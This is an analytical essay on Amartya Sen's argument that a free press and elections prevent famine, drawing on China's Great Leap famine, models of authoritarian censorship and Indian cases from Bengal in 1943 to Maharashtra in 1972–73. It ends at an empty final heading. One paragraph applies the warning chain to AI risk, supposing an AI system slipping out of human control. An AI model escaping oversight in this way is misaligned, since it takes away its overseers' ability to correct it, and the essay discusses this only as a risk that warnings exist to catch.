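# Do a free press and elections prevent famine? India, China and early warnings about AI risk

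## The claim and the two countries behind it

Between 1959 and 1961 a famine in China killed tens of millions of people, probably more than any other famine in history. It followed the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958–60 in which Mao Zedong, chairman of the ruling Communist Party, tried to quickly industrialise the country and collectivise its farms. Few people outside China knew of the famine at the time. India was about as poor as China then, and it has had severe droughts and floods since, but its last famine that killed millions was in Bengal in 1943, four years before British rule ended.

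Amartya Sen, an Indian economist who saw the Bengal famine as a child and won the Nobel Prize in 1998, attributed the difference to politics. His best-known wording of the claim is in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (July 1999): "no substantial famine has ever occurred in any independent and democratic country", so long as its press was relatively free. He reasoned that a government learns from newspapers where people are starving, and that elections and public criticism make it dangerous for the government to do nothing.

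In that sentence, "independent" excludes colonial India, and "substantial" allows for smaller disasters. One possible example is the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, which Sen counts as a famine averted. *Making Famine History*, by the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2007), cites an estimate of 130,000 famine deaths there. It is safer to say that India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since 1943 than to say it has had none.

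### Famine, chronic hunger and excess deaths

A famine is a sudden collapse in some groups' access to food that raises deaths well above the normal level. It rarely starves a whole population. A farm labourer who loses a season's wages can go hungry near a stocked market, while the trader who owns the stock eats as usual. Sen uses the word "entitlement" for the food a person can get by growing it, earning it, buying it or being given it.

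Relief agencies need a more precise definition than this, and since 2004 they have had the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a shared system for grading food crises. Under its rules, an area is in famine when at least one household in five faces an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day from starvation or from malnutrition and disease together (IPC 2024). If that death rate held for a year, it would kill about 7 per cent of the population. But the area can be small. In July 2024 the system's review committee found famine in a single camp for displaced people in Sudan. A place can therefore meet this definition with far fewer deaths than Sen had in mind, so his claim is best read as one about mass famine.

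Chronic hunger, meaning lasting undernourishment that shortens lives without a sudden crisis, is far more common than famine. *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, issued by the World Food Programme and four other UN agencies, estimates that about 645 million people, or 7.8 per cent of the world's population, faced hunger in 2025. Sen never claimed that democracy had solved this problem. In a December 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, he estimated that at least a third of India's rural population was badly nourished. He thought the government could ignore them because their hunger was orderly, causing no run on the market and no visible crowd of the dying. A conference report from UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute in Helsinki, described it as a paradox that China had conquered endemic hunger without eliminating famine, while India had done the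 reverse.

Historians measure famines in excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected at normal death rates. Most famine victims die of dysentery, typhus or some other infection, so an official who wants a low figure can record the infection as the cause of death. In British India, according to Ó Gráda, the governor of Bombay conceded 150,000 "famine related" deaths for 1876–78, but an official inquiry later put the number at five million.

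The arithmetic is simple. A 2021 health study, *Early-Life Exposure to the Chinese Great Famine and Later Cardiovascular Diseases*, grades the severity of the famine in each Chinese province this way:

excess mortality (%) = (average death rate in 1959–61 − average death rate in 1956–58) ÷ average death rate in 1956–58 × 100

Suppose that in a county of 500,000 people, 12 of every 1,000 die in a normal year and 30 of every 1,000 die in each famine year. The county then has 9,000 more deaths a year than normal, an excess mortality of 150 per cent.

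The count of excess deaths depends on which years are treated as normal, and that is hard to decide. Sen dates the Chinese famine from 1958. If he is right, a baseline that includes 1958 contains some famine deaths and makes the excess look too small. Estimates of missing births also depend on the baseline. Missing births are not excess deaths, though some writers add them to the human toll. Ó Gráda reports that the estimate for China falls from 25 million to 20 million when the benchmark moves from 1954–57 to 1955–58. Choices like these help explain why academic estimates of the Chinese death toll run from 15 million to 43 million. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, a 2023 study, gives about 30 million as the most commonly mentioned figure.

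A different baseline can also turn the comparison against India. A table in Sen's *Food and Freedom* (1987) lists 29.5 million deaths from the Chinese famine and 3.8 million "normal" excess deaths in India in 1985 alone. The Indian figure is the number of deaths beyond what India would have had at China's lower death rate. At that pace, India lost as many people every eight years without a famine as China lost in its famine. Anyone who cites the Chinese deaths in favour of democracy also has to account for the Indian ones.

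### India and China around 1960

India and China are natural to compare because both were enormous, poor and mostly rural, and both had new governments. India became independent in 1947, and the Communist Party took power in China in 1949. According to Sen, life expectancy in each country was not much above 40 in the early 1950s. He also cites an estimate by the economist Simon Kuznets that output per head in 1958 was about 20 per cent higher in China than in India.

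India was a parliamentary democracy under a constitution that came into force in 1950, and all adults could vote. Jawaharlal Nehru had been prime minister since independence. His Congress party won the first three general elections, in 1951–52, 1957 and 1962, so comfortably that it was still unlikely to lose national office. It was more likely to lose power in the states. In 1957, voters in Kerala, in the far south-west, elected the country's first communist government, though Nehru's government dismissed it two years later.

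India's privately owned newspapers, published in English and in the regional languages, could print what a reporter found in a hungry district and name the minister responsible. Opposition members could then question that minister in parliament or in a state assembly. But the government ran the radio, and most adults could not read a newspaper. Writing in The New York Review of Books as late as 1982, Sen put the literacy rate at 36 per cent. Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter, suspended much of the freedom of the press and the opposition during the "emergency" of 1975–77 and lost the election that followed.

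Chinese voters could not remove Mao. He chaired the party and dominated its decisions even after he stepped down as head of state in 1959, and the national legislature contained no opposition. The central government sat above provinces, prefectures, counties and people's communes, the huge collective units into which the party had moved nearly all peasants by the end of 1958. Cadres, officials whom the party appointed and promoted from above, ran every level. The central government learned the size of the harvest through upward reporting, in which lower officials pass information to those who judge and promote them. It used those figures to plan procurement, the state's compulsory purchase of grain from the countryside. A commune that overstated its harvest could therefore lose grain its members needed to eat. In India most farmers worked their own or rented land and sold what they could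 spare, so the two countries differed in more than their politics.

The Chinese Communist Party also controlled the press. The Xinhua news agency wrote one set of reports for the public and another, in confidential bulletins, for senior officials. In 1957 the party had invited criticism, then punished about half a million of its critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. A county official who found villagers starving in the winter of 1959 could lawfully tell only his superiors, if he dared.

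Little news of the famine got out of China. The geographer Vaclav Smil, whose 1999 article is the subject of ENN's *China's great famine 40 years later*, says that refugees who reached Hong Kong described what they had seen, but Western listeners mostly dismissed them. Smil also found that the 1997 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* left the famine out of its table of famines of the past two centuries. Chinese leaders acknowledged its extent only after Mao's death, nearly twenty years after it happened.

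### Five steps for a warning

A warning of disaster has to get through several hands before it saves anyone, and it can fail at each of them. The warning chain divides the journey into five steps. Take a district where the rains have failed:

1. Someone sees the danger: a village accountant walks the fields in September and finds that half the rice has no grain in it.
2. Someone reports it: the accountant sends the true figure to the county office, although the county has promised a record harvest.
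3. Someone with power believes it: the provincial governor compares the figure with cheerful returns from the neighbouring counties and decides that the bad one is right.
4. The warning gets action: the governor stops grain leaving the district and pays wages on road works, so that families can buy food before their stores run out.
5. Outsiders can back the warning if officials fail: the governor sits on the report, a newspaper prints photographs of the empty market, and the opposition reads the story aloud in the assembly until the government gives way.

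A reporter who visits the village may also notice what no official wrote down, which is why Sen (1987), in *Africa and India*, calls an active news media perhaps the best early-warning system a country can have.

The third step is harder than it looks, because some alarms are false or inflated, and a leader who hesitates over a warning is not always acting badly. By Ó Gráda's account, an American-funded monitoring system had marked Niger as needing urgent attention before the end of 2004, and Niger's government had an emergency plan. The World Food Programme raised the alarm in March 2005 but failed to attract donors. Aid agencies rushed in after press coverage in July, and food and medicine began to arrive in volume in August. By the end of the year, a crisis that was supposed to threaten 800,000 people with starvation had largely disappeared. Ó Gráda lists Niger among the cases where agencies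 that depend on emergency appeals were tempted to overstate the danger.

Villagers whose harvest has failed can't tell whether the government never heard about it or heard and did nothing, because no grain comes in either case. The chain is useful mainly for distinguishing these two failures, ignorance and refusal. Ignorance means nobody told the leader, so the break is in seeing or reporting. Refusal means the leader was told and did not act.

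Sen's own cases include both. The political theorist Lawrence Hamilton, in *Amartya Sen said no democracy, with a free press, has ever had major famines*, recounts Sen's point that Beijing believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did, because local officials had hidden their failures. In Bengal in 1943, the authorities had a tested set of relief rules, the Famine Code, but deliberately never invoked it, as the governor explained to the viceroy in a letter that Sen cites.

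The remedies for ignorance and refusal have little in common. Leaders who don't know about a famine need better information, which can come from crop surveys by people who do not answer to the county, unannounced inspections, and protection for officials who report poor harvests. A one-party state can set up all of these without holding an election. More information does not help when a leader already has it and refuses to act. Someone must be able to impose consequences for inaction, whether voters, a court, a newspaper or colleagues strong enough to overrule the leader. Better reporting might therefore have prevented China's famine under the same political system if most of the deaths resulted from ignorance, but it would not have if they resulted from refusal.

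Real cases can mix the two. A leader who punishes people for bringing bad news will soon stop receiving any, so his ignorance is partly his own doing. Mao later complained that without democracy "there can be no communication between top and bottom". Hamilton reports Sen's comment that Mao had noticed only half the problem, because he wanted the information democracy would bring him but overlooked the pressure it would put him under.

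People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have taken up this old argument because a warning about a dangerous AI system would have to go through the same five steps. An engineer would have to notice that a system was slipping out of human control and report it, perhaps against the interests of an employer or a ministry, to someone who could stop it. That person would have to believe the report and act on it. If nothing happened, someone outside would need a way to force action.

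## Sen's argument and its rivals in theory

Sen worked out the economics of famine before he wrote much about its politics. His book *Poverty and Famines* (1981) asks why people starve. The political argument followed in 1982, in the Coromandel lecture in New Delhi and the essay for The New York Review of Books. Its fullest treatment is by Drèze and Sen (1989), in *Hunger and Public Action*, which Sen wrote with the economist Jean Drèze. Together with *Democracy as a Universal Value*, these texts contain five premises and a conclusion:

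1. In a famine, some groups lose their means of getting food while others go on eating.
2. The state can restore those means quickly and cheaply, usually by paying people to work.
3. Whether a drought or flood becomes a famine therefore depends mostly on whether the government makes a serious effort in time.
4. A free press shows the government early where people are starving.
5. Elections, opposition parties and newspapers make it politically dangerous to do nothing.
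6. A democratic government with a free press will therefore make the effort, and its country will have no substantial famine.

Sen's argument does not imply that a dictatorship must have famines. A dictator may prevent one out of decency or fear, but no institution obliges him to. In *Sen on famines and democracy*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Daniel (2005) pointed out that Kenya had avoided famine since independence, though it was not a democracy for much of that time. Such a case is consistent with Sen's conclusion, which a single large famine in a democracy would refute.

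### Entitlements and cash relief

Sen wrote in the first paragraph of *Poverty and Famines* that starvation "is a characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat". It need not mean there is too little food. The London Review of Books's review, also titled *Poverty and Famines*, called it startling that in several recent famines the food supply had fallen only slightly or not at all.

A family that buys its food can eat only as much as its income will buy. Suppose a farm labourer earns 2 rupees a day and rice costs half a rupee a kilogram, so a day's pay buys 4 kilograms. A flood then halves the number of days he can find work, and traders who expect a poor harvest double the price of rice. His pay now averages 1 rupee a day and buys 1 kilogram, although the district may hold as much rice as it did a month earlier. A weaver or a herder can end up in the same position if people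 stop buying cloth or goats. A boom can also leave some people unable to buy enough food, if other people's incomes rise and push up food prices.

Sen calls this loss of purchasing power a "pull failure". He contrasts it with a "response failure", in which people have money but food does not arrive, for instance because traders have cornered the supply. Cash relief can remedy a pull failure. If a government pays people to dig wells or build roads, they can buy food, and traders then have a reason to bring it. When people in a starving region have too little money, food may even leave the region. Food left Ireland for England in the 1840s, and the Ethiopian province of Wollo for Addis Ababa in 1973, because buyers elsewhere could pay more.

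Cash wages also mean that a weak administration doesn't have to find lorries and run relief camps, and the labour requirement discourages people who don't need the money. Sen concedes that such schemes do little for the sick and disabled. He also wants the state to store and trade grain so that private dealers cannot corner the market.

The sums are small for a national budget. Daniel reasoned that even a very bad famine would rarely kill a tenth of the population, and that the poorest tenth often consumes only about 3 per cent of national output. The government would have to replace perhaps half of that consumption, or 1.5 per cent of GDP.

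Sen's favourite evidence is a comparison of grain supplies. According to *Food and Freedom*, the Indian state of Maharashtra had about 84 kilograms of cereals per head in 1973, even after shipments from elsewhere. The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had about 138 kilograms in its worst year of the early 1970s. Sen counts the Sahel as a famine and Maharashtra as a famine averted. The death toll that Ó Gráda cites for Maharashtra weakens the contrast, but it gives little support to the idea that grain per head determines who starves.

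Sen's economic account of famine has critics. Osmani, in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, examines the complaints that the approach fits only some famines and that it contains nothing new. A website hostile to Sen, *Academics contest Amartya Sen's "facts" on famine*, quotes the demographer Tim Dyson, who concluded in 1996 that falls in food supply probably contributed to all five of the famines Sen had studied, without fully explaining them. Sen's political argument can hold even if these critics are right, because it assumes only that the government could have got food to the hungry at a bearable cost, by moving grain, importing it or paying wages.

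Sen's economic argument fits China awkwardly. Sen acknowledges that food output per head fell sharply after the Great Leap Forward. Most Chinese peasants in 1959 also ate what their commune had left after state procurement rather than buying grain in a market, so wages for road-building would have helped them little. Their entitlement depended on how much the state took, so the cheap remedy, if there was one, was to take less or send some back.

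### Information and incentive

Ministers can learn from a newspaper report about starvation their own officials may have missed. Voters can learn from the same report that the ministers now know. Sen usually presents these two mechanisms together, but one can fail without the other.

A ruler who knows people are hungry but has nothing to fear from them has the information but no political incentive, and will act only if he wants to. Sen says the Famine Codes of British India worked well when officials applied them, but no voter could make a governor invoke them. Some rulers even gain from a famine. Daniel, drawing on a book by the economist Peter Griffiths, notes that whoever controls the grain supply can profit from rising prices, and that a government that waits for television pictures of the dying receives its aid in cash, which is easier to steal than rice.

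A ruler who would fall if there were a famine has an incentive to prevent it, but his subordinates may be too frightened to tell him that one has begun. Relief then arrives only after the deaths have become impossible to hide. Daniel says this was apparently a regular danger in Malawi, where the leaders of the national women's movement headed off at least one famine because only they felt able to tell the truth. A free press can also raise false alarms. Senegal once had to return aid and apologise to donors after local news reports convinced the government that a famine was coming.

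The two mechanisms also depend on each other. Voters in the capital cannot punish neglect that they never hear about, so elections without a free press are a weak threat. A press without elections still has some influence. In 1943, editorials in The Statesman, a Calcutta newspaper, helped push the colonial government into a late and feeble response. Historians can best tell whether a government didn't know about a famine or refused to act by checking how long it took to change course after accurate reports reached its leaders. A government that didn't know changes course soon, while one that refuses carries on for months.

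The incentive mechanism is the more contestable one. Sen writes that a government facing elections and criticism "cannot help but make such an effort". Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, objects that this rests partly on assumptions about human motivation rather than on evidence. Famine victims are usually a small and poor minority, and it isn't obvious why the well-fed majority should vote on their behalf. (The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess later built a formal model of how informed voters discipline politicians.)

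Sen's explanation includes political attitudes as well as electoral incentives. In the 1982 essay he says that the "moral and political consciousness" of India's elite would not permit a major famine. In remarks that a blog reposted as *amartya sen on china and india* (2013), he adds that Indians "instantly politicised" famine because British rule had begun with one in 1769 and ended with another in 1943. If he is right, some of India's protection came from national memory, and a democracy with a different past might have less protection.

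Drèze and Sen use the wider term "public action" for what citizens do as well as what the state does. It can be collaborative, as when villagers join a health campaign, or adversarial, as when a newspaper attacks a minister. They argue that state services easily decay when the public stops watching. A one-party state can organise a great deal of collaboration, but it forbids adversarial action, which both of Sen's mechanisms depend on.

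### Why the same pressure fails against chronic hunger

According to Sen, India's newspapers and opposition parties respond at once to a few deaths from starvation but hardly at all to the undernourishment of millions. Deaths in a drought are sudden and have an obvious remedy. When a landless family eats too little every year, reporters have no event to write about, and opposition parties can't point to a particular week in which the government failed.

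Cost partly explains why India prevented famine but not chronic hunger, because chronic hunger needs spending every year and famine relief stops when the rains return. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because Sri Lanka, which was about as poor as India and had a similar political system, distributed free or subsidised rice for no more than 5 per cent of national income. Sen reckoned that the same share in India would have been less than one year's growth. Life expectancy was then about 66 in Sri Lanka and 52 in India. He blamed India's choice on an elite of officials, business people, commercial farmers and professionals, which supplied the leaders of every party from left to right and stood to gain more from growth than from feeding the poor.

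*Hunger and Public Action* accordingly treats famine and chronic deprivation in separate parts, with different remedies, and its comparison of deaths in India and China is unfavorable to India. On this theory, elections and a free press act as an alarm for a particular kind of disaster, and a slow harm that falls on people without influence may never set it off.

### How much the wording matters

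Sen has made weaker and stronger versions of his claim. In 1982 he wrote only about India, which had seen "no major famines since independence". In a lecture to the Carnegie Council, Sen (1997) extended the claim to every independent democracy with a relatively free press, but ruled out only "substantial" famines. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he wrote that no famine at all had ever occurred in a "functioning democracy".

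Whether a case counts as a counterexample depends on the qualifiers in Sen's claim. In *Does Democracy Avert Famine?*, Massing (2003) reported that families in Rajasthan and Orissa were eating bark and grass, and that possibly thousands of people had died, while the Indian government held a surplus of more than 50 million tons of grain. If that was a famine, it refutes Sen's 1999 version but not his 1997 version, because thousands of deaths in a country of a billion people are hard to call substantial in the sense that the Bengal famine was.

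The word "functioning" causes more trouble. Sen listed Zimbabwe among the poor democracies without famine, although Robert Mugabe's government harassed journalists and the opposition. Daniel suspected that the claim was built to have no counterexamples, since little could contradict it if democracy is defined loosely enough to include Zimbabwe and famine narrowly enough to exclude the country's hunger and rising death rate. Commenting on his post, Scott Martens described the opposite danger. If a democracy has a famine, people can always say that it was not functioning, which makes the claim true by definition.

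Sen's general account of democracy adds to the risk that his claim becomes true by definition. *Democracy as a Universal Value* requires free discussion and uncensored news as well as fair elections, so concealing a famine would itself make a government fall short of democracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by grading each country's elections and press in the years before a food crisis, and by choosing a threshold of deaths before counting them. Daniel's restatement avoids the word "democracy". He says that a government that cares about its people and controls its territory has no excuse for a famine. This is safer, but it doesn't explain what makes a government care.

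### How autocrats learn

Sen's theory does not explain in detail how a dictator deals with his own ignorance. Economists and political scientists have since offered several explanations, which start from the problem that troubled Mao. A ruler needs to know what his officials are doing, but he may be unable to find out without his subjects learning it too.

In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin assume a dictator who wants to stay in power and enjoy the income it brings. He relies on officials whose effort he cannot see. Free media reveal how well the officials perform, so he can reward or punish them, but citizens read the same news and may revolt if it shows the regime to be bad. A secret police force can watch officials without informing the public.

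A stripped-down version, simpler than the authors' own model, shows the trade-off. Let *R* be the ruler's income from oil or other natural resources, *G* the extra income from better-run government, and *q* the added chance that free media lead to his overthrow. He gains from free media if

(1 − *q*)(*R* + *G*) > *R*, which is the same as *G* > *qR* ÷ (1 − *q*)

If a free press brings a one-in-ten chance of overthrow, the better government it allows has to be worth more than 10 to the ruler when *R* is 90, and more than 100 when *R* is 900. The oil-rich ruler has more to lose and less need of competent officials, so he suppresses the press. The three economists tested this prediction across countries over time and found less media freedom where there was more oil, especially in non-democracies.

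Their dictator either frees the media or does not. In *China's Strategic Censorship*, Lorentzen (2014), a political scientist, lets him choose something in between. The workings are clearest in an earlier version, Lorentzen (2009), in *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship*. A central government sets a limit on bad local news and a punishment for any official whom the press exposes. Each official decides whether to be corrupt. Whether a community does badly depends partly on its official and partly on conditions across the country, which nobody observes directly. The press reports on communities in trouble until it reaches the limit. Each unhappy community then decides whether to revolt, and a revolt is likelier to succeed the more of them join. Hence:

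reported share of communities in trouble = the smaller of the true share and the limit

Suppose the limit lets newspapers report trouble in at most 10 per cent of communities. If 6 per cent are in trouble, newspapers report them all. If 40 per cent are, newspapers report a quarter of them, and readers know only that the true share is 10 per cent or more. An unhappy community cannot tell how many others would join it, so it stays quiet. The limit must not be too high, because readers who notice that reporting has stopped will infer that discontent has passed that level.

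More reporting lets the government control its officials with lighter punishments, because corrupt officials are more likely to be caught. But it also helps the public judge when a revolt would work. This trade-off leads to four policies.

| Policy | What the press may report | Officials | Revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media freedom | All local bad news | Honest | Occurs when discontent is widespread |
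| Loose censorship | Local bad news up to a limit | Honest | Never |
| Strict censorship | Little or none | Corrupt when they get the chance | Never |
| Blackout | None | Corrupt when they get the chance | Possible, because people already expect the worst |

Loose censorship serves the party best when corruption seriously harms the economy, the party's other ways of watching officials are weak, and its rulers have a lot to lose. It also requires a united leadership with precise control over editors, and a ban on criticism of national politics. Less intuitively, an extension in the 2014 article shows that information the government cannot control, such as news on the internet, may lead it to allow the press less freedom, because the public already knows more than is safe for the government.

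In this model, rulers are well informed about scattered local failures but poorly informed about a national disaster, which is troubling for famine prevention. Lorentzen assumes that a government that censors the press also loses sight of the true level of discontent. In the example above, the government sees every case when 6 per cent of communities are in trouble, but only a quarter of the cases when 40 per cent are.

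Research on Chinese censors is consistent with the fear of coordination on which the model depends. The main finding of King, Pan and Roberts (2013) is the title of their paper, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals and found that censors tend to tolerate criticism of the government's performance and to block challenges to the party's leading role. Censorship was far more likely when one text did both. The sample is small, but the last result matters here because a report that villagers in one county are starving is about performance, and it becomes political if it adds that the party's own policy is starving them.

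A different theory gives the dictator an incentive closer to the electoral one Sen describes. In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) assume that citizens overthrow a ruler they think is incompetent, and that they judge him by their living standards, by propaganda and by what a well-informed elite says through independent media. Such a ruler has good reason to prevent a famine, but once one has started he has just as much reason to censor the news of it, buy the elite's silence or equip the police.

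### What the theories predict for China after Mao

On Sen's premises, China remained exposed to famine after Mao's death because its citizens still could not vote the party out or read an opposition newspaper. Good leaders might feed the country well, and Sen grants that an authoritarian system under intelligent and humane leadership can act faster than a democracy, but he expects its serious mistakes to last longer. His example is health insurance, which China handed to the market in 1979 and, by his account, restored at full speed only in 2004. The absence of another famine does not contradict his theory, which does not imply that one had to occur. The theory would face a real difficulty if the central government repeatedly corrected its own grave mistakes quickly and without outside pressure.

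Egorov, Guriev and Sonin would predict a fairly open press in China, because the country has little oil for its population and its leaders after Mao relied on economic growth to stay in power. But in 2007 Freedom House, a monitoring group, ranked China 181st of 195 countries for press freedom, below Saudi Arabia and Russia. One country cannot disprove a statistical tendency, and the party had other ways to monitor its officials. Still, a choice between free and unfree media describes China poorly.

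Lorentzen's version does better, though he designed it with China in mind. He argues that market reforms and decentralisation gave local officials new chances to steal, that party discipline could not check this, and that the leadership therefore let investigative journalism grow from the early 1990s. Reporters learned to aim at low-ranking officials and "solvable problems". The model implies that news of a county's failure will often get through, that censorship will tighten when trouble spreads, and that a warning against the leadership's own policy will meet the most resistance. This kind of press would be worst at handling a case like the Great Leap Forward, a central policy that failed in many provinces at once. Newspapers are useful to the party mainly where its own monitoring of officials falls short, so better internal surveillance should lead it to allow them less freedom.

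## Case histories from India, from Bengal in 1943 to the present

### Bengal, 1943

In January 1943 the viceroy of India, Lord Linlithgow, told the premier of Bengal to find more rice for export to Ceylon, "even if Bengal itself went short". Ó Gráda quotes the letter at the start of *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, his study of the famine. Japan had taken Burma the year before and cut off Bengal's usual rice imports from there. A cyclone had damaged the winter crop, and war spending had driven up prices in Calcutta. By the summer, rural labourers, fishermen and craftsmen could no longer afford rice, and many walked to Calcutta and died on its pavements.

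The authorities could see all this, so the first step of the warning chain worked. Their failure was mostly a refusal to act rather than ignorance. They blamed hoarding, and H. S. Suhrawardy, the provincial minister for food supplies, wanted officials to preach a "doctrine of sufficiency", meaning that Bengal had enough rice if people would stop storing it. Sen also thinks Bengal had enough, but he concludes that the poor needed money to buy it. The Famine Code would have obliged officials to offer them paid work, but the governor chose not to invoke it.

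Wartime censorship largely kept the famine out of the newspapers at first. The rules did not clearly cover pictures, and Ian Stephens, the editor of the British-owned Statesman, used this gap to publish photographs of the starving on 22 August. His harshest editorials followed in mid-October, when by Sen's account the famine had been raging for about five months. One attacked Leo Amery, the minister for India in London, who had told parliament that about 1,000 people a week were dying. Later that month a new viceroy, Lord Wavell, visited Calcutta and put the army to work distributing food. Stephens's campaign surely helped, but nobody can say how much of the change was due to him and how much to Wavell.

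Bengal had an elected provincial government, but only a minority of adults could vote, and the governor and viceroy could overrule it. The 1943 famine is therefore a case of famine under a censored press and very weak electoral pressure. The official inquiry estimated 1.5 million deaths, and Sen estimated about 3 million. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna later estimated about 2.1 million.

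### Bihar, 1966–67

Bihar was among the poorest states in India when the monsoon failed in 1966, a year after a bad harvest across the country. *Famine Prevention in India* (Drèze, 1988) puts Bihar's grain crop for 1966–67 at 48 per cent of normal. In the districts of Patna and Gaya it was about a fifth of normal. Even after huge imports, the food available per head fell by roughly 30 per cent.

Officials knew of the danger early, and the first relief works opened in October 1966. But the state did not declare a famine until 20 April 1967, two months before the rains, which make relief works very hard to run. Under Bihar's rules, the state was supposed to declare a famine when prices were high, many people had turned out for relief work, and more than 1 per cent of the population had lived on public doles for over two months. Drèze finds that Bihar had met these conditions by late February,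 if not before.

A general election was held that same February. Drèze, drawing on the political scientist Paul Brass, calls the reasons for the delay entirely political. The Congress party ran the state until the vote and would have had to campaign right after declaring a famine. It lost, and the coalition that replaced it made the declaration. Sen's argument depends on a government up for election fearing a famine more than the news of one. In Bihar, the election gave the opposition a reason to call the crisis a famine, but it also gave the ruling party a reason to play it down.

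In a survey about which months had been hard, people in Bihar named November, December and January more than 360 times each and February only 82 times. The delay therefore meant that most of the relief came after the worst hunger.

The relief depended heavily on American grain. President Lyndon Johnson released the shipments a little at a time, to press India to change its farm policy. By June 1967 the American charity CARE and the UN children's fund were giving a daily meal to about 4 million people, mostly children and mothers. The relief works, which under the Famine Code should have been the main form of help, employed fewer than 450,000 people on average in the first half of the year. The closure of the Suez Canal that June put the relief at risk, because so much of it was food from overseas. The Indian government had also made matters worse by banning private grain trade between zones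 of the country. By August coarse rice cost more than four times as much in Bihar as in the northern state of Haryana.

Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that all this meets Sen's own criteria for a famine, which are a sudden collapse in how much people eat and a sharp contrast between groups. His best evidence is a survey of diets in seven villages in May 1967.

| Area | Cultivators (calories a day) | Labourers (calories a day) | All classes (calories a day) |
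|---|---|---|---|
| Severely affected | 1,840 | 1,210 | 1,450 |
| Moderately affected | 1,740 | 1,280 | 1,510 |
| Least affected | 2,660 | 2,280 | 2,470 |

Labourers ate 14 per cent less than cultivators where the drought was mild and 34 per cent less where it was severe. Sen's economics predicts this pattern. The survey covered only 132 households, but two other surveys also found that people were eating far less.

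The evidence on deaths is weaker. Myhrvold-Hanssen reports that Bihar's registered death rate was 34 per cent higher in 1967 than in 1968. The rate was 11.4 per thousand in 1966, 13.9 in 1967 and 10.4 in 1968, so the excess over 1966 is only 22 per cent. Neither year is a good baseline, because people were already starving in late 1966 and 1968 followed an excellent harvest. In a population of 52.5 million, the excess over 1968 implies about 184,000 extra deaths, and the excess over 1966 about 131,000. But registrars missed many deaths, and a separate sample survey found no clear rise in Bihar as a whole. The rise is much harder to dismiss in the worst districts, such as Gaya, where the registered rate was 24.6 per thousand in 1967 and 8.1 in 1968.

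Foreign writers nevertheless presented Bihar as a triumph of relief, and one of them wrote that nobody had died of starvation. Drèze found "precious little evidence" for such statements. He noted that one influential account came from the official in charge of Palamau, a badly hit district, and another from the prime minister's information adviser. In a more critical report, a Jesuit priest who had organised much of the relief in Palamau blamed the trade ban, poor grain storage and corruption in the irrigation department. By his account, Indira Gandhi, then prime minister, called the report "too important to be disclosed".

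Sen's defenders can rightly reply that far fewer people died in Bihar than in Bengal. Bengal had about 60 million people in 1943, not many more than Bihar in 1967, but compared with the higher of the two Bihar death tolls, Bengal's official toll is eight times as high and Sen's estimate is sixteen times as high. Drèze himself has no doubt that people in Bihar would have starved on a massive scale without relief. Myhrvold-Hanssen is probably right that Bihar had a famine, but it was much smaller than Bengal's.

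### Maharashtra, 1972–73

Maharashtra, in western India, had three years of drought in a row. In 1972–73 it harvested 49 kilograms of cereals per person, against about 64 in Bihar in 1966–67. This time the state government kept the main principle of the old rules, which was to offer paid work to anyone who came for it, but it departed from them in other ways, such as selling subsidised grain through ration shops. At the peak, in May 1973, nearly 5 million people a day were breaking stones, digging wells and building roads. In Bhir district more than a third of the rural population worked on these projects that spring. Drèze calculates that the projects provided a billion days of employment in twelve months.

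The relief works had many faults. Wages were meagre, and the labourers broke nearly 30 million cubic metres of stone, which the state took years to use. But most of the officials, charity workers and villagers Drèze asked said the promise of work had been real. The whole operation cost about 1,500 million rupees, enough to buy roughly a million tonnes of grain at local prices.

He also traced where the pressure came from. Members of the state legislature asked 696 questions about the drought in 1973 alone, and newspapers covered it at length. Labourers, many of them women, surrounded government offices or stopped officials' jeeps until they got work. Local politicians competed for the credit when a new work site opened, and district officials saw a chance to distinguish themselves. Of the Indian cases, this one fits Sen's theory most closely. Much of the pressure came from people who believed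 they had a right to work and knew whom to blame if they did not get it.

Much of the food, however, came in illegally. The government had again banned private grain trade between states, and its ration shops delivered 3 or 4 of the 12 kilograms a month it had promised each person. Merchants smuggled in much of the rest because labourers now had wages to spend, and officials ignored the smuggling.

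This smuggling also affects Sen's favourite comparison, between Maharashtra and the Sahel. His figure of 84 kilograms of cereals per head in Maharashtra leaves out private trade. A national household survey from the time implies that people ate about 140 kilograms a year. Such surveys overstated consumption by up to a fifth, so the true figure could be as low as about 112. At that level, Maharashtra still had less grain per head than the 138 kilograms Sen gives for the Sahel, but the gap was about half as large as he supposed.

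The state's sample survey put the rural death rate at 14.5 per thousand in 1972 and 13.1 in 1973, within its usual range. Another official bulletin gave 15.6 for 1973, with a warning to treat the figure with caution. In a rural population of about 35 million, the difference is nearly 90,000 deaths, which approaches the toll of 130,000 that Ó Gráda cites. Whether the state averted a famine therefore depends on which figure is right. Nutrition surveys support the lower one. Among young children in the worst-hit areas, 69 per cent showed no clinical sign of malnutrition in Maharashtra in 1973, compared with 38 per cent in Bihar in 1967.

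Not everyone thought that a famine had been averted. *1972-73* (Deepak 1974), an article in the Delhi magazine Mankind, called it the year of the great famine. It reported that, by the government's count, 8.3 million people across India were on relief works in early May, against a maximum of 2.5 million in 1966–67. Deepak thought this showed how many people were desperate enough to work for less than they needed to live on. Drèze thought similar numbers in Maharashtra showed that the state had reached them, and both readings can be true.

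### The Famine Codes or the vote?

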